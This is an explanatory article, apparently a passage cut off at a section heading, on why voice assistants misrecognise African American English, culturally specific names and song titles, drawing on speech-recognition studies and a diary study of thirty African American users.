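# Why voice assistants fail to recognise slang, culturally specific names and song titles, and how users experience these exclusions

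## How a spoken request becomes a call or a song

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests, such as placing calls, playing music, sending messages and answering questions. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's assistants run on phones, in cars and on home speakers. They have long relied on automatic speech recognition (ASR) programs, called recognisers, to turn recorded speech into text. Recognisers make mistakes with everyone's speech, but they have particular trouble with slang, African American English, names that aren't Anglo-American and song titles with unusual spellings. These mistakes lead to calls to the wrong person, the wrong song or garbled messages.

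An assistant may play the wrong song because the name is hard to recognise or because it recognises some speakers less accurately than others. The name of the electronic duo MSTRKRFT is hard for a recogniser whoever says it, because nobody spells the word that way outside the music catalogue. An everyday word such as "test", however, may be recognised correctly for one speaker and wrongly for another. Trials with a single speaker can find the hard names, but showing that one group fares worse requires comparing groups of speakers.

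### The path of one request

A user might say "Play 'Two High' by Moon Taxi" to request a song by an American band. *Play PRBLMS*, a 2018 study of music search by voice by Springer and Cramer, describes how an experimental app for the streaming service Spotify handled such requests. The app sent the audio over the internet to a commercial recogniser, got back the most likely transcription, and passed that text to a search service connected to an index of tracks. A general assistant has more to do, because its user may want anything from a timer to a phone call. It works in four stages: transcription, interpretation of the intent, entity resolution and action.

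Transcription turns the sound of a request into written words. When it fails, the user may see the wrong words on the screen, hear the assistant read them back, or hear a different song from the one they asked for.

The system must then work out what the user is asking for. "Play" signals a music request, "Two High" is the title and "Moon Taxi" is the artist. Errors at this stage puzzle users more because the words on the screen are correct but the response makes no sense. As a hypothetical example, an assistant that gave too much weight to "Taxi" might offer to book a ride.

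The third step, entity resolution, matches a transcribed named entity (the name of a person, place, artist, song or organisation) to one item in a music catalogue or contact list. Springer and Cramer use MSTRKRFT to show how this can fail even when the transcription is perfect. Suppose the intended pronunciation is "Master-craft", the user says exactly this, and the recogniser writes "Master craft". The search service compares that text with the catalogue, often by edit distance, which is the number of single characters one must add, remove or change to turn one string into another. Turning "master craft" into "mstrkrft" takes five edits (remove two a's, an e and the space, and change c to k), which is a lot for an eight-letter name. The search fails to find the artist, and the assistant either tells the user that no such artist exists or plays music by someone whose name is a closer match.

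In the last stage the assistant starts the track, dials the number or sends the message. Chat-style language models cannot do this on their own. When Amazon introduced its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, it explained that such models do not inherently support APIs, the interfaces used to send instructions to other software, and that it had built an architecture to connect them to tens of thousands of services and devices. An error at this stage might play the right song on the speaker in the wrong room. The type of action also affects how serious an earlier error becomes, since a listener can stop a wrong song after two seconds, but by then a wrong call has already rung someone's phone.

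Errors made early in this chain usually carry through to the later steps. *Speech-to-Retrieval (S2R)* (Variani and Riley, 2025) gives an example from Google's voice search. A user asks for "the Scream painting", meaning the picture by Edvard Munch, but the recogniser transcribes the "m" as an "n", and the search engine returns pages about painting screens. The search engine processed the text correctly, but it typically can't fix a transcription error because it never receives the audio that could have resolved it.

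### Why a likely phrase beats the one spoken

The classic recogniser has three parts. An acoustic model converts the sound into phonemes, the distinct units of sound in a language. A pronunciation lexicon maps strings of phonemes to words; in Springer and Cramer's example, /k/, /æ/ and /t/ map to "cat". A language model then estimates which sequences of words are likely, based on how often words follow one another in a large body of text. A word missing from the lexicon is called out of vocabulary, and this type of recogniser cannot write it, so it writes the nearest match from its lexicon instead.

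Voice assistants misrecognise the title "Two High" even though both words are in their vocabulary and among the most common in English. As Springer and Cramer note, its sounds fit three spellings, "to high", "too high" and "two high", and the language model gives "too high" the highest probability because people write it far more often. For each candidate, the recogniser multiplies a score for how well the phrase fits the sound by a score for how likely the phrase is in general. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

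| Candidate | Fit to the sound | Occurrences per million phrases | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too high | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 86% |
| to high | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 11% |
| two high | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 3% |

The phrases in all three rows sound alike and fit the audio equally well, so their general frequencies determine the result. Speaking more slowly or clearly doesn't change it. Contextual biasing, which raises the score of words that are more likely in context, could change it, but with these invented figures "two high" would need a boost of more than thirtyfold. Springer and Cramer chose the song because it was popular when they wrote, so a listener asking for those sounds may well have wanted Moon Taxi. A language model trained on general text, however, had no basis for predicting the band's spelling.

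The same multiplication puts rare names at a disadvantage even when no other word sounds like them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a surname fits the recording ten times better than a common word does, but the common word is a thousand times more frequent in the training text. The common word then scores a hundred times higher, so the system selects it.

A recogniser does not always choose the likelier phrase, though. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) describes an earlier test in which a speaker of West Yorkshire English said "I had a bit of dessert" and the recogniser wrote "I had a bit of Giza". "Dessert" is clearly the likelier word there, so the recogniser must have matched sound to word too poorly for context to correct the error, which is a different fault from the one in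 "Two High". The paper's own test used thirteen young men with non-standard British accents, recorded in a quiet room. Most of the recogniser's substitutions sounded similar to the spoken words, but most did not keep their meaning.

### Single networks, and what the assistants use now

Newer recognisers, called end-to-end systems, fold the three parts into one neural network that maps sound directly onto text. Developers train them on very large collections of transcribed recordings, such as the 680,000 hours used for Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI. Because it has no separate lexicon, such a network can in principle spell a name that never appeared in its training data, but in practice it tends to produce words that did. Harrington and colleagues explain that it uses the sound to work out what the speaker uttered and its learned knowledge of language to predict the most probable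 words. The preference for "too high" therefore remains, but it is now inside the network, and engineers can't correct it by editing a word list. For these systems, "out of vocabulary" is used more loosely to describe a word that the training data almost never contained.

The main assistants on sale in late 2026 have moved towards large models that handle sound and text together. Voice products used to chain separate models for recognition, language processing and speech output, according to VentureBeat's interview with Amazon's head scientist for artificial general intelligence. Amazon describes its Nova Sonic model as a single architecture for speech and text, and Alexa+ uses that model's speech encoder, which turns sound into a representation the rest of the system can process. In June, Apple (2026) announced a Siri rebuilt on foundation models, which are large networks that serve many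 tasks. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, so owners of older phones keep the earlier Siri. In a technical account of those models, Apple reported that one network trained on several kinds of input now handles dictation on its most capable devices, and that people who compared the two preferred its text to the old system's by 44.7% to 17.6%. Requests to Siri may be processed differently. On Google's speakers, Gemini for Home is replacing Google Assistant. In *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, Keverenge (2026) reported fixes in late November to follow-up commands and to stopping music.

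Google has gone furthest in web search, where, Variani and Riley write, its Voice Search no longer produces a transcript before looking for an answer. One network turns the spoken question into a list of numbers, a second does the same for documents, and training makes the list for each question similar to the lists for documents that answer it. Web search can tolerate some imprecision because several pages may answer the question, but a call request has to end with one entry in one contact list, however the assistant processes the sound.

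### Word error rate, and the names it hides

Developers grade recognisers by word error rate (WER). A person writes down what the speaker said, and a program lines this reference up with the machine's transcript using as few edits as possible. It counts the words the recogniser replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I), and divides by the number of words actually spoken, N:

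WER = (S + D + I) / N

"Play Two High by Moon Taxi" has six words. If the recogniser writes "Play too high by Moon Taxi", it has made one substitution, so the WER is 1/6, or 16.7%. "Play Two High Moon Taxi" has one deletion and the same WER. The missing "by" would hardly affect a search, but "too" instead of "two" may bring up a Stevie Wonder song. Harrington and colleagues give a similar example, in which a recogniser might write "I was at home" as "I was home" or "I was not at home". Each version has one error relative to the four words spoken, so the WER is 25% for both.

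Recognisers have improved greatly on this measure. Harrington and colleagues report that good systems in 2005 had a WER of 20% to 30%, and the best on a public leaderboard now reach about 4.4%. Yet some users still cannot get an assistant to call a friend.

Much of the answer is that names make up a small share of speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recognisers in October and November 2026, streaming the audio live as in dictation. One member of the team read out 106 English messages like those people send at work, with phrases such as "send it to Maria" and "post it in Notion". Of the 10,776 words in the messages, 183 belonged to names of people, products and apps. A system from the company Deepgram had the largest gap, getting 81.4% of the name words right and 91.1% of the others.

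That 9.7-point gap barely changes the WER, because names are only 1.7% of the words (183 of 10,776). It adds about 0.2 points (0.097 × 1.7), or some eighteen wrong words in more than ten thousand, which nobody comparing two products would notice. A recogniser that replaced each of the 183 name words with a single wrong word, and made no other mistake, could not address a message to anyone, yet its WER on these messages would be 1.7%, far better than the leaderboard's best average.

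The arithmetic holds for any test in which names are rare, but the 9.7-point figure is less certain. Mansoor and colleagues made thirteen such comparisons, including repeat tests of two systems in a second setting. After they corrected statistically for the number of comparisons, only Deepgram's gap remained clear, and they ran Deepgram without its option for adding custom vocabulary. Two AssemblyAI systems showed gaps of under one point. Much of the difference also came from messages the reader whispered or recorded with a fan running; in a quiet room, no system had a clear gap. With only one reader, even one who deliberately varied accent, the test cannot show whether some groups of speakers fare worse. The researchers work for a company that sells dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, though they have released their English recordings and all the transcripts for others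 to check.

Google's experience with voice search supports this on a larger scale. Variani and Riley took typical spoken queries, had people transcribe them perfectly, and ran both the perfect and the machine transcripts through the same search engine. The perfect transcripts gave clearly better results in every language tested. But languages with a lower WER did not reliably get better search results, which suggests that it matters a great deal which word the recogniser gets wrong.

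### Slang, dialect and accent

Users often say that an assistant fails to understand their "slang", a word they use for accents and dialects as well as slang itself. Slang is a group's informal and often new vocabulary, such as "rizz" for charm. An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. A dialect differs from other forms of the language in grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation, and linguists often prefer the neutral term "variety".

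African American English (AAE) is a variety in this sense. Many but not all African Americans speak it, and some writers call it AAVE or African American Language. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) traces its origin to the contact that enslaved Africans and their descendants had with British-based dialects of English, African languages and, in some cases, creoles. AAE varies by region but has a shared core of rules. These rules are exact, though schools and public opinion have long treated them as mistakes.

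Under one rule, speakers may simplify a group of consonants at the end of a word, so "test" becomes "tes'" and "cold" becomes "col'". They do this more often before a consonant than before a vowel. Speakers of other varieties of English do it too, at different rates. A second rule, the null copula, lets speakers leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", but only in the present tense and only where mainstream English would allow a contraction such as "she's". They keep the verb in "She was happy", which is in the past tense, and in "I know how happy she is", where "she is" can't be contracted. A third feature, habitual "be", marks something that happens regularly, so "he be working" means that he usually works, not necessarily that he is working now.

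For a recogniser these are separate problems. "Rizz" may be missing from its training data, and new recordings or an added word can fix that for everybody. "Test" is already in the vocabulary, so adding it again will not help if the system's acoustic training included few examples of "tes'". In "She happy" the words are ordinary and the pronunciation may be too, but a model trained mostly on mainstream text will rate the sequence as unlikely. In a list of known causes of recognition errors, Harrington and colleagues class slang as a property of what is said, and accent and ethnicity as properties of the speaker.

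A short request can contain a dialect verb form, a reduced word ending and a named entity, as when somebody asks for "that song she be playin'" and adds an artist's name. If the wrong song starts, the person can't tell from the music which of these the assistant got wrong.

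## What thirty African American users reported in a two-week diary study

When a voice assistant plays the wrong song or calls the wrong contact, people usually form a theory of why it happened. Researchers call this error attribution. Someone who blames their own speech may try to change it, while someone who blames the product may stop using it. Few researchers have studied these experiences. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech recognition for speakers of African American English and similar varieties. Only 11 came from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology, while 31 came from machine learning and language processing.

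In the diary study *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) had thirty African Americans report on their use of voice technology, especially its failures, over two weeks. Earlier researchers had measured how many words recognisers got wrong for Black speakers, but according to the paper, nobody had yet studied how those errors affected the speakers.

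### Who took part and what they did

Mengesha and colleagues recruited participants through dScout, a company that runs diary studies on people's phones. Of the 1,865 people who filled in a screening survey, thirty African Americans completed the study, and each received $150. All were native English speakers, with a mix of ages, genders, incomes and education levels. The researchers note that dScout's panel members, who need a fairly recent smartphone, tend to be richer, better educated, more urban and more at ease with technology than the general population.

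Participants had to use voice technology at least a few times a month, including in one or more Google products. They also had to have experienced errors and to believe the way they spoke had caused them. This last condition limits the findings most, because it excluded anyone who blamed the errors on a noisy room or a weak connection. The study can't show how many African Americans connect recognition errors with their speech, since all thirty participants did so before their first diary entry, but it can show what people who make that connection experience and how they explain those experiences.

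The study had five parts. On the first day, participants described what worked well and badly for them, how voice technology made them feel, and whether they had ever changed the way they talked to get a different result. Next, for five days, they reported occasions when they dictated something or gave a command, with a one-minute video on how satisfied they were. They then described a bad experience and re-enacted it on video or in a screen recording. In the last part, each person carried out one of seven randomly assigned tasks, such as calling a close friend or getting directions to a grocery store. A diary can record small annoyances that people would have forgotten by the time of an interview, though some answers here concerned events from before the study.

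The study produced 640 written answers to open questions, 1,080 answers to questions with fixed options and 240 videos, which the researchers transcribed by hand. To quantify the open answers, one researcher read all the answers to each question and noted up to eleven recurring patterns. Any pattern that appeared in at least two answers became a code, a short label for one kind of response, giving 124 codes in total. This method stays close to what people said, but it depends on one researcher's judgement of which answers belong together.

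### What went wrong

Seven of the thirty participants (23%) said voice technology worked badly for sending, answering or dictating messages. Three (10%) mentioned music, three mentioned email, and three said it had trouble with specific names. These percentages count people who mentioned a problem, so they don't measure how often the technology failed. Messages may top the list only because people dictate messages more often than they request songs. The counts are also very small. Even if the thirty had been a random sample, three out of thirty would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

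One participant, a man in his mid-twenties from Chicago, asked Siri to make a phone call. It rang the wrong person without confirming the name first, which led to an awkward conversation. He said he would have had Siri say aloud whom it was calling "as a final double check". Mengesha and colleagues do not report which name he asked for or whose phone rang. Siri may have transcribed the name wrongly, or transcribed it correctly and then picked the wrong contact. In either case, a spoken check would have given him a chance to stop the call, as it would for a caller of any background.

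A participant from Peoria, Illinois, had a message go out that meant the opposite of what they intended, which wasted a lot of the recipient's time.

Twenty-two people explained why they were dissatisfied, and some answers fell under more than one code. Eight people (36%) had received wrong results because the system misheard them, seven (32%) said it had not understood a command, and seven (32%) said they had ended up doing the task by hand. Six (27%) complained of transcription errors in messages and four (18%) of having to proofread. Several complaints concerned lost time. A woman from the Bronx who had to reread her dictated text and then delete and add words said she "might as well have typed it out" herself.

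### Whom the participants blamed

The participants also explained in their own words what had caused the errors, and the researchers grouped their answers.

| Explanation | People (of 30) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The technology's design doesn't cover accents and slang | 9 | 30% |
| It doesn't understand the person's speech patterns | 6 | 20% |
| The user misspoke, spoke too fast or otherwise caused the error | 5 | 17% |
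| It assumed that the person meant something else | 4 | 13% |
| Its programming doesn't cover the person's words, phrases or ethnic names | 3 | 10% |
| It didn't hear the person correctly | 2 | 7% |

Twenty-four of the thirty participants blamed the technology and five blamed themselves, if each person appears in the table only once. One answer can fall under two codes, so the number who blamed the technology may be somewhat lower, but Mengesha and colleagues also conclude that most participants blamed it.

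The largest group combines accents with slang, probably because that is how people talk about the problem. But a misheard "tes'" and an unknown "rizz" need different fixes, and the nine answers can't show which kind of error was more common.

When participants answered a separate fixed-option question about which of their personal attributes had come to mind when errors occurred, only six of the thirty (20%) chose race. The same share chose their region or location, and at least one participant named both. These results contradict the researchers' claim in their discussion that African Americans attribute errors to "their race rather than the system".

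The contradiction shrinks if one separates the cause of an error from the blame for it. A user can believe that her pronunciation caused a mistake and also that the company should have built a product that could handle it. One participant from New Jersey held both views, thinking that the spelling or pronunciation of ethnic names had played a part and suspecting that programmers had entered only common, non-ethnic names. The theory is partly right, but more common words can still outscore a name after it has been added to a recogniser's lexicon.

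Interviews from the same year as the diary study show more fully how users assign blame. Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 African Americans who identified as speakers of AAE for *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities on African American Language*. Many traced the failures to who had designed the products and whose speech was in the training data. "I don't ever blame the technology; I blame the people that made it," said one, who assumed that no Black programmers had been in the room. Another, who has a friend named Jhamal, said that Siri gets Black-sounding names wrong. A third preferred to speak of designers' ignorance rather than racism, but thought the result could still be discriminatory. The researchers found some interviewees through a large technology company's internal message boards, which may help explain why training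 data came up so often.

People sometimes blame themselves for recognition errors even when they know they are not at fault. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, collected answers from 215 speakers of underrepresented varieties of English in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. One participant in Tucson, whose first language is Navajo, described always wondering what they had done wrong, but added that it isn't really the user's fault. To explain this, the paper draws on research about women of colour at work, which found that ambiguous slights, such as being overlooked, led to shame and self-blame, while more obvious ones led to anger at the person responsible. A recognition error is usually ambiguous because the assistant gives no reason for it. The explanation is plausible, but Liang and Wassink did not test it, for example by telling some users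 why an error had occurred.

### Technology "not made for" them

According to Mengesha and colleagues, participants felt that the technology was not made for them. The man whose phone called the wrong person described the intended user as "the standard middle-aged white American" and said that he wasn't one. He was in his twenties, so his complaint was about age as well as race. The New Jersey participant thought that technology companies might not employ enough people from different cultures to cover a wider range of voices. A young woman from Baltimore objected to having to change "how I speak and who I am" to use a device.

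Only 14 of the thirty participants answered the question about whom the technology works better for. Five (36% of those who answered, and a sixth of all participants) said white people, and five said people without an accent. Two each (14%) named people with an American accent, speakers of standard American English, and people with more precise grammar. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a majority of African Americans think speech recognition works best for white speakers or speakers of standard English, but they base this on a majority of 14 people, from a group chosen partly for its views on the subject.

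Other researchers have found the same feeling among people who did not have to blame their speech for errors in order to take part. Liang and Wassink gave their participants a list of problems, and 115 of the 215 (53.5%) ticked cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion. In Atlanta, where most participants were Black, 38 of 86 (44.2%) did. However, everyone in the sample spoke an underrepresented variety, and the list may have prompted people to tick a problem they would not have raised themselves.

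The feeling can also arise with writing tools, which receive text rather than sound, so the user's accent can't be the cause. In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Black users of AI writing tools said that the software marked names common in their community as misspelt but rarely did this to names they associated with white people. One concluded that the technology "wasn't built for us". Somebody who finds a cousin's name underlined in an email, and then hears an assistant get the same name wrong, could easily put both down to the same neglect.

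### Emotions and changed speech

Twenty-three participants (77%) said that errors made them feel frustrated, 17 (58%) bothered, 16 (55%) disappointed, 15 (52%) angry and 10 (36%) anxious. Most of these percentages are slightly too high for thirty people, which suggests that one or two skipped some items. Mengesha and colleagues point out that people who feel discriminated against also report frustration, anger and anxiety. But people feel frustrated and angry when a printer jams too, so these emotions alone don't show that participants took the errors as discrimination.

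Participants were more specific about race and place. A young woman from Garland, Texas, said that because of her race and location she tends to speak in a way that some voice technology may not understand, and that she gets different results when she doesn't use her dialect. Her linking of race and location makes sense linguistically, since AAE varies by region.

Twenty-eight of the thirty participants (93%) said they had changed their speech for a device. The researchers describe this as participants modifying their dialect, but the question they quote was whether people had "ever modified the way you talk", so someone who had once spoken more slowly or loudly could truthfully answer yes. One man said he speaks very clearly and leaves out the slang he ordinarily uses, which changes his vocabulary and articulation but not necessarily his grammar. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that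 they don't know which features people changed. Three of the researchers later worked on a study of recorded speech in which AAE speakers adjusted their rate and pitch to their audience, according to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024).

Heldreth, who co-led the diary study, had experienced something similar. In Google's *Racial Equity in Everyday Products*, she describes asking her first smart assistant, "What's da weather gonna be like today?" The assistant didn't understand her, even after several tries with different pitch and enunciation. It answered when she asked again in the most stereotypically white American voice she could manage. This is a single anecdote, but the speaker, device and question were the same, so her pronunciation probably made the difference. The experience gave her a good reason to study the problem, and may also have shaped what she expected to find.

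Changing their speech bothered 20 of the 30 participants (67%) and frustrated 16 (53%). Twelve (40%) felt disappointed, ten (33%) angry and five (17%) self-conscious. They disagreed on whether race was the reason they had to adapt. Of the 28 who responded to the statement that they had to change how they talked because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, 15 (54%) agreed, five of them strongly. Four were neutral and nine (32%) disagreed, eight of them strongly, even though they already believed that their speech caused the errors.

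### The missing comparison group

All the participants were African American, so the figure of 93% is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Most people who use voice assistants have probably repeated a request more slowly at some point. The way the researchers chose participants adds to the difficulty, because people who think their speech causes errors have an obvious reason to change it. In Liang and Wassink's Atlanta sample, 58.1% said that they changed how they spoke or code-switched (moved between varieties of a language to suit the situation). Liang and Wassink asked how people cope when recognition fails, not whether they had ever changed their speech, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat 93% as the rate for African Americans in general.

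Google has since made the comparison publicly. In *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, Heldreth (2023) wrote that Black users "in particular" change their speech to be understood by voice products. The diary study can't support that comparison, though Google may have had other research that does. Heldreth also wrote that when people avoid AAE while talking to a device, the recordings the company collects rarely contain natural AAE, so it has less of the speech it needs to train a better recogniser.

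Other evidence suggests that the participants' suspicions were reasonable. A 2020 test of speech recognisers from five companies, which Mengesha and colleagues cite, found about twice as many word errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. The diary study had no white participants with whom to compare emotional effects, but Wenzel et al. (2023) made that comparison in an experiment with 54 Black and 54 white users.

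Google's part in the study raises a different concern. All five authors worked for Google or dScout, Google Research funded the work, and Google also gave the ethical approval. The three Google authors designed the study, and the two from dScout carried it out and analysed the answers. The findings are unflattering and show little sign that Google played down the faults of products like its own. The greater problem is that Google keeps the answers confidential. The researchers published their recruiting questions, research design questions and codes, but outsiders can't check whether the researchers coded a given answer correctly.

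Mengesha and colleagues concede that some of the failures may have nothing to do with race. For example, contact dialling might go wrong equally often for people who don't speak AAE. The Chicago man's wrong call is good evidence of what such an error is like for the caller, but it can't show that Black users experience more of them. The same is true of the three people who had trouble with music, since a title like "Two High" is hard for every listener to find.

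In Liang and Wassink's study, a participant on the Gulf Coast reported that dictation doesn't recognise slang such as "chile", that requests for songs with slang titles fail, and that Siri calls the wrong person because it doesn't understand most of the names "with black cultural roots" among the participant's contacts. A white caller might have just as much trouble with the same names, but would probably have fewer of them in their phone and so run into the problem less often. A recogniser that worked equally well for every speaker saying the same name could therefore still serve some groups worse.

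Wrong calls also happen to people from other backgrounds. For *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh, most of them multilingual, who had all had bad experiences with voice assistants. A South Asian American woman said she has to mispronounce her relatives' names on purpose to get her assistant to call them. An Indian man said his grandmother started using Siri because she found the iPhone's screen hard to navigate. Her relatives then received calls meant for other people, some in the middle of the night. They assumed the technology worked and kept telling her she was saying the commands wrong. When they visited, they found she had been saying them correctly. They replaced the iPhone with a flip phone and taught her to use speed dial.

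## Why African American English is misheard: the 2020 test of five companies and its successors

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) compared how accurately systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribed recordings of Black and white speakers. Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Later researchers have looked for the features of African American English that cause the extra errors, and examined whether newer recognisers make fewer of them.

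### Nearly twenty hours of matched interviews

Koenecke and colleagues used two collections of interviews that linguists had recorded to study how people talk. The 73 Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) and lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; or Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American town in North Carolina. The 42 white speakers came from Voices of California and lived in Sacramento or rural Humboldt County.

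The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They then matched snippets across the two collections by length and by the speaker's age and gender. Gender mattered because recognisers tend to do worse with men's conversational speech than with women's, so a surplus of men in one group could produce a gap by itself. This left 2,141 snippets per group, with 19.8 hours of audio in total. The researchers also standardised spellings in the transcripts so that these differences would not count as errors, changing "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts, for example, because no recogniser writes "aks".

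All five systems had higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. Microsoft's had the lowest rates, 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. Apple's system appeared to transcribe the audio as it played, which may explain its poor results with both groups.

The averages understate how often a transcript was useless. The average WER across the five systems was above 50% for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. Black men had the highest WER, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. White men and women were much closer, at 21% and 17%.

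These figures measure the companies' speech recognisers and may not apply to their assistants. According to Stanford University's *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, the team ran the tests in spring 2019, using online services sold by four of the companies and, for Apple, an iPhone app the team had built. The companies do not disclose whether Siri or Alexa used the same versions. People also talk differently to an interviewer than to a phone. If Black users already avoid AAE when they give commands, as many in the diary study reported, the gap may be smaller for commands than for interviews, but only because those users are doing extra work.

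### How identical phrases pointed to sound

Black and white speakers might use different words, build sentences differently or pronounce the same words differently, and any of these could produce a gap in recognition accuracy. Koenecke and colleagues tried to separate these possible causes.

The researchers first examined vocabulary. Because the companies keep their word lists private, they built an approximate list for each system from every word it had transcribed at least once during the test. Google's list of 8,852 words covered 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of those the white speakers used. Slang and local words do cause errors, but these interviews contained too few unknown words to account for a gap of 16 percentage points.

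To examine grammar, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If a model gives every word in a sentence a probability of 1 in 50, given the words before it, the sentence has a perplexity of 50. Perplexity is calculated as the exponential of the average negative log probability per word. The companies' language models were private too, so the researchers used public ones, including GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI.

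Over all the snippets, GPT-2 predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers', with an average perplexity of 45 against 55 (lower means more predictable), and two other models put the groups in the same order. The researchers think this is partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280), which makes speech easier to predict. Based on the text alone, the Black speakers' speech should have been slightly easier to recognise. Some AAE grammar was harder for GPT-2 to predict. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "He's a pastor", and "Where they from?" had 570, against 20 for "Where are they from?"

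That left pronunciation. Koenecke and colleagues searched the interviews for identical short phrases spoken by a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age. They found 206, each five to eight words long, such as "and then a lot of the" and "and my mother was a".

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
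| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

A language model gives the same words the same probability whoever says them, so the difference here must come from the audio. The average WER over the five systems was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The ratio is about two to one, as in the full recordings, but the gap in percentage points shrank from 16 to about 10 because the systems made fewer mistakes with everyone on short strings of common words. Koenecke and colleagues describe the two gaps as equally large, which is true only of the ratio.

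The researchers concluded that the errors came mainly from the acoustic models, which the companies had probably trained on too little speech from Black people. The first conclusion follows fairly directly from the phrases. The second is a reasonable guess, since the training data is private. If that data included few examples of "test" pronounced "tes'", the model could easily score a more common word higher.

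### The objection about where the recordings came from

The sound of a recording depends on the room, the microphone and the storage medium as well as the voice, and in this study every Black voice came from one collection and every white voice from another. Comparing identical phrases removes differences in wording but not in recording. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov call this problem "confounding by provenance" in the title of a 2024 paper. The speaker's group and the source of the recording vary together, so one can't tell which causes the errors.

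Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged that the recordings were made differently across sites. The interviewers in Princeville used cassette tape in 2004, while those at the other four sites made digital recordings between 2014 and 2017. Region was also a problem, because all the white speakers were Californians and all the Black speakers lived in the East.

Their main reply rests on dialect density, the number of AAE features in a snippet divided by the number of words. One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." A linguist counted five features in those 13 words, including the missing "t" at the end of "at" and the use of "done" for a completed action, which gives a density of 0.38. The linguist scored 150 snippets this way, 50 from each site.

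| Site | Speakers | Average dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | Black | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | Black | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester | Black | 0.047 | 20% |
| Sacramento | White | not scored | 18% |
| Humboldt County | White | not scored | 15% |

Errors rise with dialect density, as they should if the dialect causes them. Princeville is weak evidence, though, because it had the densest dialect and was also recorded on cassette. Washington and Rochester are a more useful comparison because interviewers recorded both digitally in 2016. The median WER was 11 points higher in Washington, where speakers used nearly twice as many AAE features per word. Rochester's error rate was almost the same as Sacramento's. If the way CORAAL's interviewers recorded speakers had caused the whole gap, Rochester's error rate should have been higher too.

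The evidence is inconclusive because Rochester had only 13 speakers, and the researchers say the differences between sites may be peculiar to their sample. Recording conditions could still account for part of the 16-point gap. A firmer answer would require recording Black and white speakers from one region in the same way.

### The Pacific Northwest test

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of that kind in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. The recordings, made for a University of Washington collection, are of consistent quality, and the speakers were all long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest. The test used 16 people, two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, white, Chicano (Mexican American) and Yakama, a Native American people of Washington State. Each speaker read words from a list in the sentence "write ___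 today". Because everyone read the same material, differences in vocabulary or grammar could not produce a gap between the groups.

The team ran about four hours of this speech through four commercial systems in 2022, three years before the paper came out.

| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
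| Chicano | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

The gap between Black and white speakers varied across systems in Scott and colleagues' figures, although they write that the gaps were consistent. IBM's system had no gap and Amazon's had a gap of two points, so Apple and Google account for nearly all of the difference in the means. However, IBM's error rate was 14 points higher for Chicano speakers than for white speakers.

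The mean gap of five points is much smaller than the 16 points in the 2020 test, but this doesn't show that recognisers had improved. People pronounce words more carefully when reading from a list than when chatting, and Scott and colleagues expect that conversation would have produced more errors. The small sample is a more serious limitation, because one unusual voice in a group of four can move the average by several points. The paper's count of pronunciation features lists only three African American speakers. The test is good evidence that a gap can appear without any difference in region or recording quality, but it can't reliably show how large the gap is.

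Scott and colleagues also tried to link the errors to particular pronunciations. Some speakers say "cot" and "caught" with different vowels, while many people in the American West say them alike. The systems sometimes wrote "cot" for "caught", "neck" for "next" and "tess" for "test". The paper concludes that differences in vowels drive the gap, but its counts are far too low to support this. Of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made with African American speakers, only 13 coincided with any of the three features the paper counts in detail.

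Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, also compared speakers within a single setting, testing recognisers on conversations between nurses and the patients they visited at home. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 article on AI note-taking for nurses, two Amazon systems, Whisper and the open system wav2vec 2.0 all did significantly worse with Black patients than with white patients. The differences were largest in emotional and social language. Some homes may have been noisier than others, but both groups were taking part in the same kind of conversation.

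### Habitual "be"

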